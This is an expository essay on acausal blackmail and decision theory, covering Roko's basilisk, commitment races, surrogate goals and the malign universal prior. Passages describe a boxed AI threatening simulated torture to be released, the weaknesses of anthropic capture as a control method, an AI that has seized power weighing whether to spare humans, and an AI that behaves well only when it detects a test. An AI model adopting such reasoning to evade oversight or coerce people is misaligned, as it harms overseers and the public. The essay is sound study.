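An agent that reasons about how others would treat it can imagine a blackmailer, work out what the blackmailer would want, and comply before anyone has contacted it. Unlike the blackmailers discussed so far, this one need not exist or make a demand, because the agent's own reasoning produces the penalty hypothesis. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who did not help create it.

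### Roko's argument

The wiki page on LessWrong reconstructs the argument with two agents. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows Bob's exact source code, so even before anyone has built him, she knows how he will treat her. If she is certain someone will build him, she has a reason to leave the money, even though Bob has never sent her a message.

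Suppose Alice values the money at 100 units and the punishment at −500. By the compliance inequality, she pays if refusing raises the probability of punishment by more than 20 percentage points.

Whether Bob would punish Alice depends on his decision theory. By the time he runs, she has already paid or not paid. If he follows CDT, he will conclude that punishing her would waste resources. Alice can see this in his code, so she has no reason to pay. Roko had in mind timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. A TDT Bob notices that Alice, by modelling him accurately, in effect has a copy of his code in her head. Her choice therefore depends on his, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program, and a policy of punishing seems to get him the money.

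Roko applied this to the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped people would build. It would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's name for a procedure that pursues human goals while allowing for moral progress. The argument needs five premises:

1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI that acts on CEV.
2. This AI would want people in the past to have done more to reduce existential risks, because that makes its own creation likelier.
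3. It reasons as the TDT Bob does, so it treats the choices of people in the past as depending on its policy.
4. Some people alive today, especially those who have thought about this argument, can model the AI well enough to be in Alice's position.
5. The AI will seriously harm a few people if this benefits others enough.

Roko concluded that the AI may have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. He called this unjust but thought it was the kind of injustice a utilitarian would accept.

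Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI that would punish people for not donating, as Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, although many accounts describe his argument as an appeal for donations. The prediction that the AI would punish people who don't donate can be a reason to donate, but it can equally be a reason not to build the AI. When another user objected that threats of torture would bring the developers a mob with pitchforks instead of more money, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with a design that could not use negative incentives against people working on existential risk.

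Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, partly because he feared that some variant of the argument might work. The ban drew far more attention to the argument.

Yudkowsky rejected the fifth premise, at least for an AI that acts on CEV, because torture and blackmail conflict with ordinary human values. This answers Roko's case against CEV, but an AI with worse values might still use them. The other replies apply to any future blackmailer.

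### Whether the later agent would punish anyone

In a 2014 Reddit discussion, Yudkowsky began with the obvious reply that once the AI exists, punishing someone for a past decision uses up resources and can't change that decision. This reply works against a blackmailer that follows CDT but not against Roko's, because by the third premise the AI considers more than the causal effects of its acts. Yudkowsky admitted that most challenges to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma also apply to this reply. Someone who thinks that two distant copies of a program should cooperate, although neither can affect the other, can't dismiss Bob merely because he can't affect the past.

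Yudkowsky next replies that the AI would rather have people believe its threat and then use nothing on punishing them. Suppose 1,000 people have heard of the AI, 10 of them give it 100 units each, and each punishment would use 5 units. If it punishes the other 990, it uses 4,950 units. If it punishes nobody, it keeps those units and still has the 1,000 it was given. Similarly, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma does best if the other player trusts him and he then defects.

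Being a real punisher helps the AI only if people can tell a punisher from a bluffer and more of them pay as a result. With these numbers, at least 48 more people would have to pay for the extra donations to cover the cost of punishing everyone who still refuses.

A future AI saves resources by not punishing people who lived before it existed, whatever they believed, because their beliefs are already fixed. If they understand this, they should not expect punishment. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* correctly objected that the AI can't trick these people, but the argument doesn't require it to.

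Another commenter objected that an AI that bluffed this way would also take both boxes when facing an accurate predictor, which the argument assumes it would not do. A reply in the thread was that the predictor is stipulated to be able to tell a real one-boxer from a pretender, so pretending fails. The people Roko's AI tries to influence would need the same ability.

### What the target knows

Alice has Bob's source code, but nobody has the source code of a superintelligence that does not exist yet. A vague idea of one is not enough, because it would fit both an AI that carries out its threats and one that bluffs. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge needed to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. Two AI systems that knew a great deal about each other might manage it, but they would normally go to that trouble to reach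 a deal that benefits both. It would be odd for a target to make the same effort to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out her threat.

This reply is the most convincing for human targets, because anyone can check its grounds for denying the fourth premise. It would be weaker for an artificial agent that could read or run another agent's code.

The target also can't tell which future AI to obey. One commenter imagined AIs competing for help from people in the past. The first threatens those who don't help. The second adds a reward for those who do, so people prefer to support it. The third offers the same terms for a payment of one cent. The fourth drops the punishment, which most people would like better still. Another commenter replied that the AIs could promise anything, since they wouldn't have to keep their word. Both comments make it harder to see why the original threat should count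 more than the others. A rival AI might even punish people for having helped the first one.

These replies lower the probability of punishment, but not to zero. That is enough for a person who ignores remote possibilities, but it may not be enough for an agent that maximises expected utility with an unbounded utility function, because a large enough punishment can outweigh its low probability.

The future AI gains from a policy of punishing only if its actual policy affects what the agent does. But the agent can fear punishment whatever that policy is, so an agent with the wrong decision rule could spend its life obeying an AI that would never have punished it and may never exist. This is Pascal's mugging with an imaginary mugger rather than blackmail, and the agent needs the solutions proposed for that problem.

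### Whether the target can refuse

Yudkowsky also replies that a well-designed Alice would precommit to refuse Bob's demands, while still accepting exchanges that benefit both sides. If Bob's policy depends on how Alice would respond, and she would refuse, he gains nothing by committing to punish her. Roko's own premise supports this reply, since a decision theory that lets Bob commit to punishing should also let Alice commit to refusing.

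A critic in the comments under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* gave two reasons for doubt: people can't reliably precommit, and the advantage in a contest of commitments usually goes to whoever commits first. Alice lives earlier, so she can commit first, but this may not help her. If Bob reasons acausally, he may have a policy of ignoring her commitment, and if she predicts this, she has no incentive to make it. Each can keep anticipating the other in this way, and the critic's argument doesn't show that Bob gains the advantage.

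On the first point, others answered that people often do behave as if they had precommitted. Someone may drive to a distant shop with lower prices even when the fuel costs more than the saving, which pushes nearby shops to lower their prices. Similarly, the desire for revenge makes people punish an injury even when they gain nothing from it. People also sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it, so the critic's point shows only that some would give in to Bob. To make his case, Roko had to show that rationality requires people to give in.

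The person defending refusal in that thread said that some decision theories probably let agents blackmail each other across time, while others do well against predictors and still resist blackmail, but admitted that "it hasn't been formally demonstrated which theories fall into which category."

Later work on blackmail letters by Yudkowsky and Soares and by MacDermott and colleagues answers part of this, but in both analyses the blackmailer predicts the target and then sends a real letter. In Roko's case, the target must also predict the blackmailer, and each side's policy depends on its model of the other. A result about the letter doesn't settle who commits first in that situation.

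### An AI that may be in a simulation

Bob's power over Alice depends on her having a model of him. A threatener can also gain power over a target by modeling the target. A commenter on Bensinger's post described an AI confined to a box. The AI tells a person that it will create billions of simulations of him and torture them unless he lets it out, and that he might be one of them.

If he believes the AI and thinks he is equally likely to be the original or any of 999 copies, he puts the chance that he is a copy at 99.9%. Extra copies make the penalty more likely to fall on the person deciding, whereas the stranger in *Pascal's Mugging* adds victims to make the loss larger. But if the AI expects the original to refuse, it has no reason to make the copies, so the case for a policy of refusal is the same as with the computer virus.

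A developer could try to use the same uncertainty to restrain an AI. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this anthropic capture. The EA Forum wiki defines it as a method in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways that its simulators will reward. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists it among Bostrom's methods of capability control, along with confining an AI, limiting its abilities and setting tripwires that shut it down. It most resembles another method on that list, the use of incentives, but the incentive may exist only in the AI's beliefs.

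Let s be the probability that the AI is in a simulation whose makers will penalise it for breaking a rule, and t the probability that it is in one whose makers will penalise it for keeping the rule. If the penalty is L in both cases and keeping the rule costs the AI c, it keeps the rule when:

(s − t) × L > c

With a penalty of 10,000 and a cost of 50, s has to exceed t by half a percentage point. The threat can work without anyone running a simulation, as long as the AI thinks somebody might.

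The method has two weak points. First, the AI may have good reasons to make s very small. Simulations detailed enough to contain it may take too much computing power, few civilisations may last long enough to build them, or the civilisations that last may not want to build them. Second, even an AI that was sure it was in a simulation would have to guess what the simulators want. They could be testing its obedience, but they could also be studying how an AI takes power, and might reward it for doing so. Its developers can say which conduct they would reward, but the AI has little reason to think that its simulators share their wishes.

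Whether the AI's restraint can be trusted also depends on how it weighs the probability s that it is being simulated and the penalty L for misbehaving. If s is large, the AI behaves like someone who may be under observation. If s is tiny and L is enormous, its good conduct depends on the same flaw that makes it vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, and someone could reverse that conduct with a slightly better argument about what the simulators want.

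### Agents inside a universal prior

An agent with a universal prior will consider simulators even if no one suggests one, because its prior includes programs that simulate whole universes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that intelligent beings in those universes could take control of the agent's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument in three claims: many of the programs contain agents with preferences, those agents will try to influence the prior, and they will succeed.

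The first claim rests on how little information it takes to specify a universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, has a very short description but can produce very complicated patterns. Living things might evolve in some universe of this sort.

In a comment under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines a civilisation that discovers its physics is a very short program, perhaps a Turing machine with only 22 states. It has simulated many other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million of them uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. It begins to suspect that it exists because someone elsewhere is reasoning with such a prior. It therefore uses a tiny fraction of its resources to influence that person's predictions and get more of what it values in their universe.

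To do this, the civilisation works out what data the predictor has probably seen and makes its own universe output the same data. It might encode the data in star-sized clumps of matter, or in particle collisions more energetic than any in its history. Once the output has matched the predictor's data for long enough that the predictor relies on it, the civilisation changes the output to whatever prediction will make the predictor act as the civilisation wants, though it never learns whether this worked.

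This hypothesis competes with the ordinary one, that the data come from a camera on Earth. The ordinary hypothesis needs many bits to describe our physics and pick out one camera in an enormous universe. The civilisation can write its data where a short program can locate it. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and the civilisation's takes 980. Both fit the data so far, so the agent considers the second about a million (2²⁰) times more likely. If the second hypothesis then predicts a disaster unless the agent prints "heron" forty times, the agent will believe that only printing can prevent the disaster, and will start printing.

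Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes an agent expect a groundless penalty, but someone has to choose a peculiar universal Turing machine to produce that prior. If Christiano is right, a prior that nobody had tampered with could have a similar effect. Limiting the agent's utility would not help much, because the agent would be nearly certain of the false prediction.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the civilisation can't know where to write, because what happens inside a universe doesn't reveal which events its Turing machine copies to the output. In the paper's example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are then 3⁸⁰ possible rules, or about 10³⁸, and if they are all equally likely, intelligence doesn't help the civilisation guess the right one.

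The author also doubts that a sensible civilisation would try. Christiano had suggested that it could save resources by trying with a probability of only 1%, which would lengthen the hypothesis by just 7 bits. The author compares this to choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1. Nobody would toss a coin and then act as though the uncertain reward were known to be 1. Acting on a random guess can be worthwhile when the results will show whether it was right, but this civilisation gets no results.

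Christiano replied that the camera faces the same difficulty. Very few output rules read off one particular camera's data, and nobody designed the camera to be easy for such a rule to find. The civilisation can ignore rules that produce gibberish and write its data in many places at once. It only has to match more rules than the camera does. He conceded that the camera has two advantages, though he thought both were small. It comes earlier in history, and there are fewer interesting structures around it for a rule to pick out instead.

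The disagreement is about how many bits each hypothesis needs, and neither side has a way to count them. In the example above, adding 40 bits to the civilisation's hypothesis would make the camera a million times more likely instead.

Another objection is that if the universal prior reasons correctly and concludes that simulators are probably interfering, the agent should believe it and regard it as a discovery rather than an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes first accepting this objection, then coming to doubt it after conversations with several decision theorists. The reason is that a universal prior has no built-in tendency to expect that an agent or a predictor is computing it.

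An agent knows that important decisions depend on its predictions. This knowledge could help it find its own camera among all the possible sources of data, but the prior leaves it out. The civilisation does use this knowledge, because it deliberately targets predictors whose decisions matter. The civilisation's hypothesis can therefore gain an advantage over the ordinary one from a fact that should have counted equally for both.

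The argument concerns a predictor with unlimited computing power. A real machine could not run these universes. A prior that penalised long computations would give these universes less weight, but it could also lead to errors like Yudkowsky's painted galaxies.

### Using the uncertainty to protect people

In 2024 David Matolcsi proposed using an AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation to make it spare humans. Suppose an AI has seized power and can use 10 billion star systems, but would have to give up one of them to leave people alive. It assigns a 1% chance to being in a simulation run by humans who kept control of their own world. These humans test many simulated AIs and reward each one that spares people by devoting 1,000 real star systems to its goals.

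Expected gain from sparing people = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 star systems

Expected cost of sparing people = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 star systems

The AI therefore spares people, and would do so at any probability above about 0.1%, because they need so little of what it controls. The humans in this example offer a reward, so the AI could accept the deal even with a policy of refusing all threats.

But these humans are now in Bob's position. By the time they can pay, they have survived, and nothing they give a simulated AI will change their past. Under CDT, they would keep the star systems. An AI that expects this will ignore the offer, so the offer works only if they would pay anyway, like the traveller in the desert who keeps a promise after reaching the city. The offer is also worth little to the AI if it thinks it very unlikely that any humans will keep control of their world.

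The humans also have to build a simulation that a superintelligent AI can't distinguish from reality. If the AI finds a flaw, it will know that it is being tested and behave well, while an AI in the real world that finds none may conclude that it is free to do as it likes. The offer also won't motivate an AI that cares only about the universe around it, because the reward lies outside that universe.

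An AI could also adopt a policy of acting as though it were never in a simulation. It would then forgo any rewards simulators offer, but no simulator could influence it. Such an agent might be hard to design, since a powerful reasoner may arrive at simulation hypotheses in many ways.

An AI that takes simulators into account will weigh all of their offers. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that it is in a simulation whose makers offer 1,000 star systems for wiping people out, that offer is worth 20 star systems to it, twice as much as the humans' offer.

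## Where precommitment fails

A policy of ignoring simulators protects an AI only if the simulators give up when they learn of it. They might instead have a policy of penalising the AI whatever it has resolved to do.

### When both sides can commit

In the threat game, the blackmailer leaves the agent alone once he learns that it has committed to refusing. He could instead commit to carrying out his threats against everyone, including those who have committed to refusing. If the agent learns of this before it has made its own commitment, its best choice is to pay.

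Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts will hurry to commit before they have thought enough. Such an agent threatens anyone who might give in, and gives in to any threat it believes, however the threat came about. His main illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The payoffs to each driver might be:

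| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| Go straight | 0 | −10 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both do it at the same moment, they crash and each loses 10.

Suppose a driver expects his opponent to throw out her steering wheel soon. If he waits, he will have to swerve and lose 1. If he throws out his own wheel now, he loses nothing if he is first, but 10 if she has already thrown hers out without his noticing. So he should throw his out if he thinks the chance that she already has is below 10%. If each driver puts that chance at 5%, both throw out their wheels and they crash.

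The driver also gains by committing before he looks, because once he has seen the other driver throw out her steering wheel, swerving is his best choice. Kokotajlo points out that being first in such a race depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An AI that can read another's code therefore has a reason to commit before reading it, while it still knows little about the game or the other player. Adopting updateless decision theory (UDT) early is one way to do this, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

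Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more prone than people to making harmful commitments, because they can commit by changing their code and may find it easier to convince others that they have done so. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it. He is not certain that the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

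*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from 2025, argues that an agent that commits blindly, like a rock, is either too stupid to have any power or was created by something more intelligent, which others can bargain with. This bargaining works only if the creator can still call the agent back. The reply accepts that committing before reading others' commitments is like playing Chicken, but argues that real agents have more choices than swerving and going straight.

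An agent can make its commitment conditional on what others do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions a plan under which US states commit to award all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided that enough other states do the same. Conditional commitments can also solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who promises to cooperate only with someone who has made the same promise doesn't give the other player a chance to gain by defecting, as an unconditional promise would. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes the practical drawback that players have to reveal their commitment strategies or source code.

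DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains why this doesn't settle Chicken. Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to rely on each other, but the drivers in Chicken disagree about who should swerve.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. An AI could try to avoid this clash by demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But if the other AI knows that the demand is revocable, it can commit to a high demand of its own and get it. Each AI therefore has a reason to make its demand unconditional. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments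 "dual-use" because it helps with treaties and contracts but also with extortion and brinkmanship.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, try to limit the harm that comes from committing in ignorance. Their agent, Alice, plays Chicken against someone who predicts her policy perfectly, moves first and chooses his best response. If her policy is to go straight even when he does, he foresees this and swerves. But he might be a "crazy" predictor, who goes straight whatever her policy is. If p is the probability of that, then:

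Expected utility of always going straight = −10 × p

Expected utility of swerving when he goes straight = −1

Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 10%. Now suppose she chose to always go straight before it occurred to her that anyone might be crazy, and then sees the other car coming straight at her. A "closed-minded" updateless agent keeps to its plan, while an "open-minded" one works out what prior it should have started with if it had thought of this possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability of one half, going straight has an expected utility of −5, so she swerves.

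A normal predictor who knows how Alice reasons can take advantage of this. He goes straight so that she will think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from this trick. They prefer to follow the policy and sometimes be exploited. That is sensible in Chicken, where swerving loses 1 and crashing loses 10, but it still lets anyone willing to behave outlandishly influence Alice by giving her a new hypothesis to worry about.

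Two updateless agents can also crash when neither has overlooked anything. DiGiovanni points out that each will avoid reacting to what it learns about the other's demand, since reacting would weaken its position. They then play a game of Chicken in which both move at once, and each has a reason to go straight if its prior says the other is likely enough to swerve. Their priors may also differ. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he doesn't think UDT ensures it.

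The most promising reply is to keep the demands and make the conflict less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes "renegotiation programs", each of which starts by acting on its agent's original demand. If the demands clash and both agents use such programs, each agent proposes an outcome that is better for both than conflict, and they accept it if their proposals match. In one example, two AIs can't agree on what values to give a successor. Both try to take over, but the programs prevent either from setting off a doomsday device.

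Agents may also be more willing to risk a crash if it would do them less harm. If each driver lost 3 instead of 10 in a crash, throwing out the wheel would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash was below one third. The Center therefore expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't lead others to demand more, and it is still working out what would guarantee this.

### What counts as a threat

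A policy of refusing threats is no use to an agent that can't recognise them. Every threat involves a penalty, and whether something is a penalty depends on what one compares it with. Suppose an AI that runs a factory receives three messages:

- A bank will take back a machine that the factory bought on credit unless the AI pays the next instalment. The bank can sell the machine to recover its money.
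- The only manufacturer of a spare part won't sell it for less than 90. The part costs him 10 to make and is worth 100 to the AI, and he has no other customer.
- An intruder in the factory's computers will wreck equipment worth 100 unless the AI pays him 90.

The AI could compare each outcome with how things are now, or with how they would be if it had never dealt with the speaker. It could also compare the outcome with what the speaker would do if he were sure nothing would change the AI's mind.

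| Message | Compared with the present | Compared with never having dealt | Compared with what the speaker would do if the AI couldn't be moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's notice | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| The manufacturer's price | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat |
| The intruder's demand | Threat | Threat | Threat |

Under the first baseline, the AI refuses to pay the bank and loses the machine. Under the second, it pays 90 for the part and keeps only 10 of the 90 units that the sale creates. Under the third, the bank's notice counts as what Schelling called a warning, because the bank would take the machine anyway. The price counts as a threat, because the manufacturer would sell for 55, or even 20, if he were sure the AI would never pay more.

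An agent that wants to deter threats should prefer the third baseline, which identifies the penalties that depend on how the agent is disposed to respond. But to apply it, the agent has to know the speaker's alternatives. If another customer would pay the manufacturer 90, his price is a warning rather than a threat, so a manufacturer with no other customer has a strong incentive to claim he has one.

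The intruder can even give himself a motive to do the damage, by getting a rival factory to agree to reward him for it if the AI refuses. He would then really want to carry out his threat, so his extortion would look like a warning. The AI could ignore any motive he acquired in order to influence it, but it would then have to know his history as well as his present interests.

Two agents can also disagree in good faith about what counts as a threat. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullying. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

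Suppose the AIs must divide 100 units of a resource, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all 100 units, but the second can use only 50. Under the Nash solution, each gets 50, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first gets about 67 and the second about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If the first AI follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they demand about 117 units in total. Each regards the other as the bully, and they go to war although both only meant to defend themselves.

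An agent that compares policies by expected utility doesn't need to define a threat. It estimates how many demands of a given kind each policy would attract, and how much it would lose each time. It pays a bank that would otherwise repossess its machines, because refusing would not make banks any less likely to repossess. It may refuse an intruder who demands money, because paying would bring more intruders. But these estimates depend on how whoever makes the demand would react to the agent's policy, and the agent may know very little about that.

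### Yielding with a chosen probability

Some threateners don't react to the agent's policy, whether through error, malice or a fixed rule. Against them, an agent that always refuses loses 100 instead of 10. One proposal is for the agent to yield sometimes, but not often enough to make threats profitable.

The ultimatum game shows how this would work. One player proposes a division of $10, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair. If the first player offers her $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he expects slightly less than the $5 he would have got by making the fair offer. If he offers her only $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. This gives him no reason to be unfair, but she still gets something from most unfair offers, some of which may come from an honest disagreement about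 what is fair.

In the threat game, the blackmailer gains 10 if the agent yields and loses 5 if it refuses, so he profits on average only if the agent yields more than a third of the time. If the agent yields 33% of the time, he has an expected loss of 0.05 per threat. If he threatens it anyway, the agent loses 0.33 × 10 + 0.67 × 100, or about 70, on average.

The agent can yield more often if the threatener has more to lose. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight risks a payoff of −10 when he could have had −0.5 by agreeing that both should swerve. His opponent can swerve up to 95% of the time without making it profitable for him to go straight. But if a blackmailer loses nothing by carrying out his threat, any chance that the agent will yield makes the threat profitable.

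Suppose an agent that always yields would attract 50 blackmailers who pay attention to its policy, while one that yields 33% of the time or less would attract none of them. The agent will also meet some threateners who ignore its policy. Its expected losses are then:

| Threateners who ignore the policy | Always yields | Yields 33% of the time | Never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 70 | 100 |
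| 5 | 550 | 352 | 500 |
| 10 | 600 | 703 | 1,000 |

Yielding 33% of the time is always better here than never yielding. It is also better than always yielding when up to eight threateners ignore the policy, whereas never yielding is better than always yielding only when up to five do. When ten do, the agent does best to yield every time, even though this attracts 50 more blackmailers.

These figures apply to a threatener who has misjudged the agent. A malicious threatener is harder to deal with. If he gains 10 when the agent yields and still gains 2 from doing the harm when it refuses, no policy of refusal can deter him. An agent that knows it is dealing with such a person should pay him, unless paying would lead others to pretend to be malicious.

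A program that follows a fixed rule may have an author who responds to the targets' policies. Suppose it threatens 1,000 targets, who yield 60% of the time on average. Its author gains 10 each time a target yields and loses 5 each time one refuses, for a profit of 4,000. If one target switches to always refusing, his profit falls by only 9, so he will still run the program, and for that target it is a hazard that its own policy can't prevent. But if 500 of the targets use the same decision procedure and all refuse, he loses 500 overall. A target that follows functional decision theory (FDT) would take this into account if it knew how many others reasoned as it did.

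The proposal recommends always refusing when the agent knows nothing about the threatener's gains and losses. But a falling boulder has no gains or losses, and a sensible driver still swerves to avoid it. If agents yield to boulders but not to people, people can profit by making demands that won't change when the agent refuses. For example, a company can send a clerk who has no authority to negotiate. The agent might respond by treating the clerk as part of the company, but it won't always know whether someone is behind the demand.

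DiGiovanni raises a more basic objection. Under what he calls the "Fair Policy", an agent makes fair demands and rejects unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. This works against someone who chooses the best response to it. But the agent refuses to adapt to the other side's demands because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the other side can refuse to adapt for the same reason. A threatener who thinks that most agents give in to unconditional demands may make one without finding out what this agent would do.

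The plan would still work if nearly all powerful agents adopted it. DiGiovanni doubts they would, since they may face important negotiations before they are very good at reasoning about them. Two agents with the same decision theory can also model a situation differently or have different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. So a designer can expect the Fair Policy to discourage some threats, but can't count on it to discourage all of them.

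Enormous penalties also remain a problem. If the blackmailer threatens to destroy 1,000,000 units instead of 100, the agent still can't yield more than a third of the time, so it expects to lose about 670,000 units from each threat that isn't deterred.

### Penalties for the way an agent decides

All these threateners penalise an agent for what it does or would do, but someone could also penalise it for how it decides. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a "mind police" case, in which a powerful being called Omega destroys any agent that it judges to be using decision theory X. An agent that uses X can't save itself by choosing a different act, because Omega punishes the use of X whatever the agent chooses.

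An agent may even suffer for precommitting. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers developers who strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. If the AI made itself hate giving in to blackmail, the change might protect it from blackmailers, but its developers might shut it down when they found out.

Ordinary training can also work against the disposition to refuse. Casper explains that many training methods teach an agent to value each situation by the rewards it can expect from then on. In the problem with two transparent boxes, an agent trained this way takes both boxes when it sees both are full, because leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't increase its later rewards. A training method could favour leaving the $1,000 by crediting each choice with all the rewards in an episode, including those the agent had already received. DiGiovanni sees no clear pressure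 towards agents that leave the money behind, since an agent following causal decision theory can often get the same benefits by committing in advance.

For any decision procedure, one can imagine mind police who destroy the agents that use it and reward everyone else, so no procedure does best in every possible environment.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. Mechanical blackmail is fair because the blackmailer cares only whether the agent would pay, not why. The mind police case is unfair because Omega punishes the agent for its reasons.

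The distinction between fair and unfair problems is hard to make precise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what the agent does, so the problem seems to qualify as fair, but an FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. They think the FDT agent should be compared with a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of a CDT agent does. They don't know how to convert every such problem into a matching one for another theory, and they leave the formal definition of fairness open.

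It may be reasonable to compare decision theories only on fair problems, since a theory isn't at fault when someone punishes agents just for using it. But a designer also has to consider unfair penalties, because they do as much damage as fair ones. Suppose a policy of refusing blackmail saves an agent 400 units by deterring blackmailers, but someone may impose a penalty of 10,000 on agents with that policy. The policy is worth having only if it raises the probability of the penalty by less than 4 percentage points.

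The compliance inequality also applies to the choice of a decision procedure. Anyone can invent mind police who impose a larger penalty, or rival police who punish agents for failing to precommit. If the designer's utility is unbounded, the least probable of these stories could determine the design.

The designer therefore needs evidence about which penalties are likely. Blackmail is common, and developers will predictably object to an AI that changes itself irreversibly, but nobody has an obvious motive for hunting down agents that use FDT. Someone might do it to discourage designers from using the theory, but designers could deter this threat by being known to ignore it. If the hunters simply hated the theory, ignoring them would not deter them, and the designer could only estimate how likely an agent was to meet them.

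## Surrogate goals and experiments with language models

Refusing to give in to threats deters only people who respond to refusal. When someone carries out a threat anyway, the agent suffers the full harm. A designer can try to reduce that harm by giving the agent a surrogate goal, which is something the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) does not care about. If the agent cares about this goal as much as about the real harm, a threatener can threaten the surrogate instead and be just as likely to get what he wants. If the agent refuses and he carries out the threat against the surrogate, the principal loses nothing.

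According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice is afraid Bob will threaten to kill her, so she makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere unless she gives him her money, and if she refuses, she lives. People would find it hard to change their values like this, but a designer could build such a goal into an AI from the start.

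### What the principal gains

In the threat game, a blackmailer demands 10 units and threatens to destroy something worth 100. Destroying it would cost him 5. Suppose he has bound himself to carry out his threats, and the agent yields 80% of the time. The designer then makes the agent dislike the platinum sphere as much as losing 100 units. Making the sphere would also cost the blackmailer 5.

| What the blackmailer threatens | Principal's loss if the agent yields | Principal's loss if it refuses | Principal's average loss | Blackmailer's average gain |
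|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real harm | 10 | 100 | 28 | 7 |
| The sphere | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The principal's average loss falls from 28 to 8, while the blackmailer still gains 7. Baumann thinks preserving the blackmailer's gain is an advantage over refusal, which leaves threateners worse off and so gives them a reason to punish agents for adopting it. Any such punishment would target what the agent originally cared about. He suggests giving the agent a surrogate goal before trying anything that threateners would dislike.

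A surrogate goal doesn't help against someone who wants to do the real harm for its own sake, because making a sphere wouldn't satisfy them.

A surrogate goal doesn't solve Pascal's mugging either, because it is meant to leave the agent just as willing to comply as before. The stranger almost certainly can't carry out his threat, so nearly all of the agent's actual losses come from complying.

### Caring too much or too little

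The blackmailer will threaten the sphere only if this pays at least as well as threatening the real harm. With the same numbers, the result depends on how often the agent yields to a threat against the sphere:

| Agent yields to sphere threats | Blackmailer's average gain from threatening the sphere | What he threatens | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 5.5 | The real harm | 28 |
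| 80% | 7 | Either | 8 or 28 |
| 81% | 7.15 | The sphere | 8.1 |
| 100% | 10 | The sphere | 10 |

If the agent cares too little about the sphere, the blackmailer ignores it and the principal is no better off than before. If the agent cares about the sphere exactly as much as the real harm, the blackmailer has no reason to prefer either threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate, which leaves the principal only very slightly worse off.

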